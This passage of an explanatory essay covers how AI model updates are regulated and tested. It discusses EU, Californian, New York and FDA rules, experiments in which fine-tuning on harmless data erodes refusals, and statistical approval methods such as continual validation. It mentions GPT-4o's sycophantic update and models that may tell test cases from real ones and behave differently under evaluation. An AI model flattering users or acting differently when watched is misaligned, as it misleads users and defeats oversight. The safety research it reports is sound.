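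These duties came too late for the GPT-4o case. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The practical question is now what would happen if a company made a similar update to a newer model.

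The answer depends first on who makes the update. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its main pre-training run until it leaves use. Anything its own provider does to it after that run counts as further development of that model. OpenAI could therefore retrain a model many times without legally creating a new one, but throughout the model's life it must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

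Another company that modifies the model may become the provider of a new one. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, this threshold never applies to the original provider. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the new one does too.

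The Commission chose a relative threshold because the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of training examples, D. When someone retrains all the parameters of a model, N cancels out:

C(modification) / C(original) ≈ (N × D(modification)) / (N × D(original)) = D(modification) / D(original)

In effect, the criterion is therefore met if the modifier trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer. This treats large and small models alike, but it is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In the experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, 50 interactions were enough to change a small model's style. The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. In principle, the deciding factor is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities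 or systemic risk, and computing power is only an indicator of that. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the EU code calls for a new safety report

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers updates by the original provider in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

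The provider must revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as to deceive) through further post-training. OpenAI used this kind of training in April 2025. If the provider changed the model deliberately, it must complete the revised report and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

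For a full assessment, the code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for model evaluations of most systemic risks. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the provider cannot find qualified ones or the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. A company that releases a version every five hours could not fully assess each one. It would have to conclude that almost all its updates were immaterial, and keep checking whether many small changes had added up to a material one. Between full assessments, the code allows lighter tests at trigger points that the company defines.

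A repeat of the GPT-4o update would probably not require a revised report before release. The duty depends on what the provider has reasonable grounds to believe, and OpenAI expected a subtle change, had good test results and had not measured sycophancy. A strict regulator could argue, with some force, that a new reward signal and the testers' doubts were sufficient grounds to investigate further, but the provider makes the initial judgement.

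The other reason is that sycophancy fits awkwardly into the code's list of risks. Signatories must always assess four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The code defines manipulation as the *strategic* distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. ChatGPT reached a large population, but nobody had designed the update to steer people towards a particular belief. Providers must also consider other risks, and the code gives public mental health as an example. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can flatter people too. A regulator could answer that an advanced model's flattery is more persuasive and that its huge number of users makes the harm different in kind, but the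 code does not settle the question.

The code's duties after release fit the case better. Providers must monitor their models in use, and the code suggests user feedback as one method. If a company established or reasonably suspected that its model had led to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, it would have to report this to the AI Office within 15 days of becoming aware of the model's involvement, or within 10 days if the person had died. A company might therefore have to report advice that encouraged someone to stop taking medication if serious harm followed, but not flattery that only annoyed people.

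The code also requires the provider to describe in the Model Report how it decided to proceed. One accepted way of dividing responsibilities is to have systemic risk monitored by an executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. In April 2025, an executive in that position could have asked why good ratings from users should outweigh the testers' doubts. The code also bars providers from training on independent evaluators' test runs without permission, which protects those evaluations from the problem Barez raised about tests entering the training data. All of these provisions apply only to systemic risks, so a company that classified sycophancy as a matter of tone could leave it out.

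The rules are also less developed for systems that change without distinct releases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on behaviour that changes while a system is running.

### California and New York: reports on catastrophic risk

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a *frontier model*, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. According to the National Law Review, the strictest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the model would qualify.

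Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. Its published safety framework must explain how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law doesn't require a waiting period between the report and the release.

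Even if OpenAI had classed its April update as a substantial modification, the report would have contained little about the fault. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law is aimed at events such as a model helping to build a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Flattery that harms many people separately, over days or weeks, falls outside this definition.

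An older Californian requirement might fit the update better. The California Legislature's *SB 53* summarizes existing law as requiring developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, and to do so again before each substantial modification becomes available to the public. An update that trained on thumbs ratings for the first time could plausibly qualify. But the developer would only have to disclose where the data came from, not test how it had changed the model.

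New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that, as in California, large developers' frameworks must address when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. The law does not cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

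Developers in New York will also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists examples such as loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer still controls a sycophantic model, as OpenAI's rollback showed, so an update like the one in April 2025 would be unlikely to lead to such a report. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

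### The study of 143 changelogs

These laws leave companies to judge which updates are important enough to assess again. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* summarises an attempt to sort updates more systematically, by researchers working with the Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI governance. They collected 143 changelogs, the notes in which developers list what is new, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. They sorted the updates into eight types and compared each with the sources of systemic risk named in the AI Act and the EU code, such as new capabilities, access to tools and number of users.

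By this method, 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. The researchers based the first figure on whether an update belonged to a type that can add to risk, without testing the models before and after each update. For example, they say that launching the Gemini app on iPhones should trigger a comprehensive assessment because it extends the model to a new platform, even though the model's parameters may stay the same.

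The reported 61.1% and 4.8% also don't correspond to whole numbers of updates out of 143. For example, 87 updates would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%. The researchers may have counted several changes within one changelog, or left some out. This hardly affects the broad finding that developers announced new features and capabilities far more often than safety improvements. The study also found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning, so updates did change what the models could do.

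The researchers propose basing the level of scrutiny on the type of update. New capabilities, features and platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment, minor performance improvements would get a simpler one or none, and regulators would encourage safety fixes. This would save effort on routine changes, but it would probably have missed the GPT-4o update, which the essay itself uses as a warning. OpenAI regarded that update as subtle and said little about it in the release notes. Anyone classifying it by its description would have seen a modest improvement in personality and given it a simpler assessment or none. The researchers also recommend standard documentation for every change and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour over time. Monitoring would have had a better chance of catching the fault, since early use and user feedback exposed it within two days.

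## Experiments on what updates damage and how to test a long series of them

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and none of Cursor's published test suites measures whether Composer still refuses to write malware. Operators without such tests may miss a lot of damage. Experiments with small open models suggest that training on harmless material, such as school mathematics, can undo much of a model's safety training even as the model learns its new task.

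### Harmless data can remove refusals

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) imitated a service that trains a model on each customer's data. The researchers first gave the open model LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 prompts. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which discourage a model from refusing too much. They then trained copies of this model, each on one of three tasks: 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming exercises.

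Afterwards they sent each copy harmful requests from three public collections and had another model judge the answers. The *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, was 66.0% after the mathematics training, 46.4% after the programming and 6.2% after the film reviews. The rate after mathematics was more than ten times the rate after film reviews, a difference that would have been hard to predict from the content of the training data.

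Alssum and colleagues treated this loss as forgetting and tested six existing remedies. The table gives the attack success rate after each.

| Training method | How it protects earlier learning | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark experience replay | Replays stored safety examples and penalises changes in the model's output on them | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
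| A-GEM | Removes the part of a parameter change that would increase errors on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Refresh learning | Replays safety examples, with a short "unlearning" step before each learning step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | Keeps the model's internal response to the new data close to that of the safe version | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | Merges the changes from safety training and task training afterwards | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
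| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to parameters that mattered in safety training | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

The first three remedies use stored safety examples, and they worked best. Dark experience replay, which Alssum and colleagues recommend, stores the safe model's *logits* with each example. These are the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. During later training, the method minimises

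L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ E‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

where L_task is the error on the new task, x is a stored harmful request, z is the safe model's logits for it, and f_θ(x) is the current model's logits. The number λ sets how strongly the method resists change. The store can be small. The researchers used 250 safety examples with 5,000 mathematics problems.

The protection reduced task performance. With dark experience replay, the model solved 22.0% of the mathematics test problems, compared with 24.8% after plain training. Elastic weight consolidation lowered the score on code much more, from 20.7% to 8.5%. Some methods also made the model too cautious. In a version of the mathematics experiment with 10% harmful training data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests after dark experience replay, compared with 1.3% after plain training.

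That variant also shows how well the remedies resist poisoned data. When a tenth of the data was harmful, plain training produced attack success rates of 77% to 87%, while dark experience replay kept them below 6%. Learning without forgetting, which stores no safety examples, held the rate to 2.7% on mathematics, but the rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful. An operator who tested this remedy only on lightly poisoned data would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

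### Four updates in a row

Alssum and colleagues taught LLaMA2 to refuse with a fairly small dataset, so a model with more thorough safety training might lose less of it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started with models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained for safety. At the outset, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of a set of 520 harmful requests, and LLaMA-3.1-8B to 3.2%.

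The researchers then trained each model on four harmless datasets in sequence, which more closely resembles a series of product updates. The datasets covered general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The figures below are attack success rates averaged over the four stages and three repetitions.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
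|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for departing from the safe model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps each task's parameter changes separate | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The last method, Bach and colleagues' own, selects training examples by the size of their gradients. An example's *gradient* is the parameter change that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that example, and a larger gradient means the example has a stronger effect on the model. The method discards the examples with the largest gradients and trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. It requires no stored safety data, but training takes about 1.5 times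 as long.

The method helps because a minority of examples causes most of the damage. In a test with general instructions only, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 on 3,000 examples selected in different ways. The attack success rate rose to 18.4% when they chose the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% when they chose at random, and 5.8% when they chose examples with moderate gradients. Limiting the size of each training step, a standard precaution, helped much less than leaving out the examples with the largest gradients.

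The damaging examples look harmless. Many ask the model to classify something or answer a closed question, and their target answers average 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to a mismatch between these short answers and the longer ones the model normally gives. A filter that searches the training data for harmful content would pass them all, so checking the data cannot replace testing the resulting model.

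Even the best remedy did not return Qwen2.5 or LLaMA-3.1 to its starting level. The results also depended heavily on the order of training. With selection by gradient size, LLaMA-3.1's attack success rate was 18.3% in the original order, but 1.0% and 0.8% in two others. A test of one sequence of updates is therefore weak evidence about another sequence made from the same data.

All these models are small, with at most eight billion parameters, and none learned from the reactions of live users, so the results can't be used to predict how quickly a product such as Composer or ChatGPT would lose its refusals. They do show that the loss can happen without an attacker, harmful data or a badly chosen reward.

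### What a test of an update has to cover

Task scores would have given an operator almost no warning of the damage to safety. On average over the four rounds of training, Qwen2.5 scored 79.2% on a common-sense test with plain training and 79.9% with selection by gradient size, but the attack success rate was more than three times as high with plain training.

Each update therefore needs its own test of refusals, even if the data is harmless and the change has nothing to do with safety. The test should use more than one set of harmful requests, because methods can rank differently on different sets. On LLaMA-3.1, elastic weight consolidation did slightly better than plain training on the 520 requests in the main test, but worse on a more varied set called HarmBench, where its attack success rate was 31.0%, compared with 27.8% for plain training. The test should also include harmless requests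 that sound suspicious, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones.

Earlier skills need retesting too. Training Qwen3-4B on medical questions reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 76.6% to 44.1%. An update can damage skills unrelated to its subject, so the operator needs a broad set of tests that stays in use after the team moves on to other work.

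A model can also pass a safety test while being close to failure. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier research describing a "safety basin", a region of parameter values within which a model stays safe. Small random changes inside the basin have little effect, but safety collapses abruptly at its edge. Several updates might therefore barely change a model's score on a refusal test before the next one makes it fail badly. The researchers estimate the remaining margin by shifting the parameters in 100 random directions and measuring how often the altered models give unsafe answers. Qwen2.5 kept 72.6% of its original margin when the 3,000 general examples were selected at random, and 83.4% when they were selected for moderate gradients. Measuring the margin is more informative than recording a pass, but it requires many more test runs.

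### Why passing each test is not enough

Suppose an operator has a good test, which gives a bad update only a 5% chance of passing. If the operator tries 50 bad updates, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, calculate that the chance exceeds one half after 14 such updates. With a stricter test, which lets through only 0.5% of bad updates, this takes 139. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, 14 updates take about three days and 139 take about a month.

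This is a worst case, because most updates by a competent team are not bad. If only five of the 50 were bad, the chance of releasing at least one would be about 23%. But the operator does not know in advance how many updates will be bad, and an automatic process that learns from a faulty reward could produce one bad version after another.

Reusing the same test cases adds a different problem. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of a version that passes the test perfectly by copying a safe program's decisions on every stored test case, but makes the wrong decision on everything else. No honest developer would build this, but a milder form happens by accident. If developers try many versions on the same cases and keep the one with the best score, they partly select for luck on those cases. Cursor has reused CursorBench for hundreds of versions, which gives this selection many chances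 to occur.

### Bio-creep

Statisticians call a related problem in drug trials *bio-creep*. Developers often have to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, small losses can add up until the latest drug is much worse than the first.

The same can happen to software. Suppose a program detects 90% of strokes, and its maker accepts any update that lowers the detection rate by no more than two percentage points. Ten updates that each lower it by one point would all pass, leaving the program detecting 80%. If the maker had compared each version with the original instead of the previous one, it would have rejected the third update.

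*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied this idea to medical AI and treated the approval of updates as a long series of hypothesis tests. Each test assumes that the new version is unacceptable, and the maker may release it only if the data provide strong evidence otherwise. A new version is acceptable compared with an old one if it is better on at least one measure and not worse by more than a set margin on any other. In the paper's simulations, the measures were sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears.

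Requiring an improvement on one measure does not prevent bio-creep. One update can lower sensitivity by 2.5 points while raising specificity by 1.25, and the next can raise sensitivity by 1.25 points while lowering specificity by 2.5. Each update looks like a reasonable trade, but together they leave the program 1.25 points worse on both measures.

Feng and colleagues therefore count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier. They propose two ways to measure the error of an approval policy. The first, the *Bad Approval Count*, is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window of time. The second, the *Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios*, allows more mistakes if the product is really improving. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark, and the approval ratio is

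E[bad approvals] / E[1 + new benchmarks]

A second ratio does the same for versions wrongly named as benchmarks. The researchers put the number of benchmarks in the denominator because a company could easily inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equally good versions.

They then designed a policy to control each measure. Both policies give the maker a limited error allowance. Each test uses up part of it, and the maker gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. Under the second policy, the maker also earns extra allowance for new benchmarks.

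The simulations compared these policies with simpler rules. The table gives results for sensitivity, and the results for specificity are almost the same.

| Approval rule | Proposed versions slowly get worse: final sensitivity | Versions alternately improve and decline: final sensitivity | Versions improve quickly: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Compare with the current version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
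| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| Control the Bad Approval Count | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| Control the ratios | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.757 |

In the first scenario, comparing each version only with the current one produced bio-creep. The final program missed 285 of every 1,000 sick patients, 73 more than the original. Comparing only with the first version prevented this but failed in the second scenario, because a maker could improve the program substantially and then lose much of that gain in later updates without performing worse than the first version. The two new policies did well in both scenarios.

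They were slower to approve good updates. In the third scenario, releasing every version immediately would have given an average sensitivity of 0.790, several points higher than either policy achieved. For a diagnostic program, this delay also harms patients, because some get the older, less accurate version for longer than necessary.

The policies also control errors only within a limited window. With an unlimited window, the maker would gradually use up its error allowance and never regain any, until almost no update could pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between. That would be a workable form of manual release for a product that changes too often for a person to approve each version.

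### When the patients change as well

These guarantees assume that the data stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a setting in which the better of two versions kept switching. Their policy approved versions that looked good only briefly, and average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for a program that never changed.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tackles this problem by learning which approval policy to trust. The method runs several policies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives each a weight. After each round, it updates the weights according to how well the versions chosen by each policy performed:

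new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

The loss measures prediction error, and λ sets how quickly the weights change. If two policies start with equal weight and λ = 1.6, the one with a loss of 0.3 ends up with about 73% as much weight as the one with a loss of 0.1. Over many rounds, the method increasingly relies on the policies that work in the current conditions.

The program can also abstain, for example by referring a patient to a doctor, for a fixed penalty. This option makes it possible to guarantee that, if the data change by no more than a known amount each time, the average loss stays below the penalty for abstaining plus a margin chosen in advance. Without the option, every available version might be bad, even under the most cautious policy.

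Feng tested the method on hospital records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019. The loss of a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was never updated gradually rose from 0.08 to 0.10, which confirms with real data that freezing a model carries its own risk. The learned policy kept the average loss at about 0.08. Releasing every quarterly update without testing did slightly better, at 0.075, because the updates happened to be good. The hospital could not have known that in advance, so the result does not support releasing updates without tests.

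The method tracks only one measure of performance, and it needs a reliable correct answer for each new case. It would be much harder to apply to Composer because Cursor usually does not know whether an accepted edit contains a security flaw, whereas a hospital knows whether a patient died.

### Continual validation

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published a method called *continual validation*, which limits the risk of error over a product's whole life, however many updates its developers try. They designed it for AI analysts, systems that examine data and make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. They want to limit false yeses, which statisticians call Type I errors and often allow in at most 5% of the cases where the right answer is no.

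The method first needs a reference analysis, usually the standard one in the field, with a known upper limit on its error rate. Each proposed update then goes through five steps.

1. **Freeze the new version.** The validator fixes everything that could affect a decision, including the model, its instructions, tools, code and thresholds. The system's memory must also stay frozen while the version is in use.
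2. **Simulate fresh cases.** The validator generates new datasets in which the right answer is no, in a range of situations called scenarios. Because nobody has seen these cases before, the developers cannot have fitted the new version to them.
3. **Calculate an upper error bound.** The validator runs the new version and the reference analysis on the same cases. It counts the false yeses and calculates, for each scenario, how high the true error rate could plausibly be.
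4. **Release only if the bound is low enough in every scenario.** Otherwise the current version stays in use, and the developers learn the result and may try again.
5. **Move on to a smaller error budget.** Every attempt counts, whether it passes or fails, and each one gets a smaller share of the total risk than the one before.

The last step solves the problem of the 50 updates. The operator chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of *ever* releasing a version whose error rate is above the limit in one of the tested scenarios. Update number r gets the share

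δ_r = 6(δ − δ_0) / (π² r²)

where δ_0 is a part reserved for the possibility that the limit on the reference analysis is itself wrong. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so all the shares together equal exactly δ − δ_0, even if the updates never end.

Suppose δ = 0.005 and δ_0 = 0. Setting δ_0 to 0 is reasonable if a mathematical proof establishes the limit on the reference analysis. The first update gets 6 × 0.005 / π² ≈ 0.00304, so a bad version has at most a 0.304% chance of passing. The tenth gets a hundredth of that, about 0.00304%. The first ten updates use about 94% of the budget, and the remaining 6% covers all later ones.

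The limit for each version must be slightly stricter than the target for individual decisions, to allow for the small chance that a bad version is in use. For a target of α = 0.05, Sun and colleagues set it at

α′ = (α − δ) / (1 − δ) = 0.045 / 0.995 ≈ 0.0452

A made-up example shows how this affects the first update. If a new version makes 400 errors in 10,000 simulated cases, its measured error rate is 4.0%. The upper bound from this count alone is about 4.6%, so the version does not pass. With 800 errors in 20,000 cases, the measured rate is the same, but the bound falls to about 4.4% and the version passes. A developer can therefore compensate for a stricter test by running more simulations.

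Comparing the new version with the reference analysis can make this much cheaper. If b is the known limit on the reference's error rate, a second bound is

b + (upper bound on errors added) − (lower bound on errors removed)

and the validator uses whichever bound is lower. In one setting, a version that adds no errors needs only 1,414 simulated datasets per scenario with the comparison, but 28,008 without it. Because the reference never changes, small differences between successive versions cannot build up as they do in bio-creep.

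The number of simulations needed also grows slowly as updates accumulate. By the same calculation, such a version would need about 2,300 datasets if it were the tenth update and about 3,700 if it were the four-hundredth. Simulated cases are available in almost any quantity, but Feng and colleagues relied on a limited supply of real patients for their tests, so they could not offer an unlimited guarantee without making approval very slow.

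### Two AI analysts

Sun and colleagues tested continual validation on two analysts that another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, kept modifying. In each run, Claude tried to make the analyst more useful without making it unsafe, as instructed. It proposed ten updates, one at a time, after seeing how earlier ones had performed. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each method of deciding which updates to release, with δ = 0.005 and δ_0 = 0.001.

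The first analyst judged whether two drug products are equivalent. Healthy volunteers take both products, and the analyst decides whether the ratio of the amounts that reach the bloodstream lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Without validation, the error rate reached 0.098, almost twice the target. With continual validation, no released version had an error rate above 0.045, and the analyst kept 82% of the attainable *power*, the ability to recognise products that really are equivalent. The researchers defined attainable power by separate runs in which they released only valid updates that increased it.

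The second analyst decided whether a shopping app should launch a new feature after a 14-day A/B test. Error rates reached 0.183 without validation but stayed at or below 0.044 with it, and the analyst kept 96% of the attainable power. In one run, Claude proposed checking the results every day instead of only at the end. Checking more often makes a good result more likely to appear by chance, and the change would have raised the error rate to 0.17. After continual validation blocked the update, Claude proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence, and the final version had an error rate of 0.043.

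Another release rule in the comparison allowed any update that clearly increased power, without checking the error rate. Under this rule, the error rate exceeded the 5% target in every run of the drug experiment, and it reached 81.7% for one version in the shopping experiment. An analyst that approves more features will approve more of the good ones, but also more of the useless ones. Companies face a similar danger when they release a new version mainly because users respond well to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

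A fixed set of test cases gave mixed results. In the drug experiment, it let through a version above the target in 20% of the runs, because some updates caused errors only in situations outside the set. In the shopping experiment, it let no such version through and kept 98% of the attainable power, slightly more than continual validation. Fresh cases are not always necessary, but an operator can't know beforehand whether the fixed set includes the situations that matter.

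Another rule tested a list of possible settings once, before the first update, and allowed only those that passed. It was safe but kept just 52% of the attainable power in the drug experiment and 80% in the shopping experiment, because it excluded any decision rule that Claude invented later.

### The guarantee stops at the simulated cases

The main limit of continual validation is that its guarantee covers only the situations the validator simulates. Sun and colleagues checked the drug analyst in 690 other scenarios and found error rates of 5% or less in at least 666 of them, with a maximum of 5.8%. The rate exceeded 5% only when volunteers dropped out for reasons connected with their response to the drug, in two datasets that the validator had not used. These results are encouraging, but the researchers could test only scenarios they had thought of, and the mathematical guarantee does not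 cover unforeseen ones.

Testing on random scenarios helps cover the gaps between known situations. In another experiment, the validator froze each version and then drew new sample sizes and other conditions at random. It rejected 12 updates that would have caused too many errors at sample sizes missing from the original set. This extends the guarantee to most of the range the validator draws from, but someone still has to choose that range.

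The guarantee also assumes that the system cannot distinguish simulated cases from real ones. That is plausible when the input is a table of blood measurements, but less so for a coding assistant. A model can sometimes tell the difference, as Cassano said of Composer. A model that behaves differently in simulation could pass every test and still fail in use.

For a chatbot, a validator could generate new harmful requests for each version and count unsafe answers, which would be much better than reusing an old list. But no one can describe the full range of what hundreds of millions of people might ask, and often there is no agreed right answer to count errors against. Testing would also take more work, because the developer would have to generate and judge every answer. Sun and colleagues mostly tested the fixed decision rules that their analysts could follow, without running the language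 model each time.

Continual validation also can't be used for online learning, because a model that changes while in service is no longer the version that passed. It suits products with separate releases and a narrow task, where experts can describe in advance what might go wrong. Many medical devices are like this. Sun and colleagues suggest using the method within predetermined change control plans, under which a US regulator approves future changes and their tests together with the device.

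## US medical devices: changes approved in advance

Sun and colleagues suggested using their method within predetermined change control plans, which already exist in the United States. In such a plan, the manufacturer of a medical device describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

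### Why a retrained device normally needs a new submission

FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same once it is in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices carry moderate risk and reach the market through a *510(k) submission*, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. New types of device with low or moderate risk can take the *De Novo* route. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence.

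FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the rules for later changes. The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must file again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, which need a supplement for almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily cross either threshold because it may alter the model's answer for any patient, including patients unlike those in the new data.

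The wait for a decision varies. MIM Software makes Contour ProtégéAI, which outlines organs on scans for radiotherapy. The company waited 220 days for clearance of an early version in 2020, according to 510k Database's *K193252 Contour ProtegeAI*, and 231 days for a later one in 2021, according to 510k Database's *K210632 Contour ProtegeAI*. An FDA record shows that a submission in January 2025 took only 27 days. It used the Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for manufacturers that change their own device and can check the change with well-established methods. In 27 days, Cursor would release about 130 versions of Composer at its fastest pace.

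FDA first proposed a way to avoid repeated submissions in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (RAPS, *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*). The act lets FDA require a predetermined change control plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not work as intended. FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025 (date from the law firm Knobbe Martens). The reissued guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as the earlier version. It also includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide when a change still needs a submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for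 Medical Devices*).

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally become legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists the changes. FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients on whom the manufacturer previously had too little data. The device must keep its intended use and, in general, its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is meant for. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device.

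The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures. Developers must not have access to the test data during training, and the data should generally come from different hospitals. FDA suggests that manufacturers explain what they will do if they reuse test data, since developers can gradually learn what it contains. It also suggests that they explain how they will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data, to defend directly against poisoning.

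For each update, the protocol should require a comparison with the original device, to protect against bio-creep, and with the most recent version, to protect improvements made since the first release. Under the statute, another company that wants to show its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version that FDA reviewed before any changes under the plan. The company can use a later version only after FDA has cleared that version in a new submission.

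If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. FDA recommends that the protocol state this explicitly. The manufacturer may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, for example, a test computer breaks, but a manufacturer could also use it to justify repeating a test until the version passes. The record of failures matters because it lets an inspector see how many attempts came before a pass.

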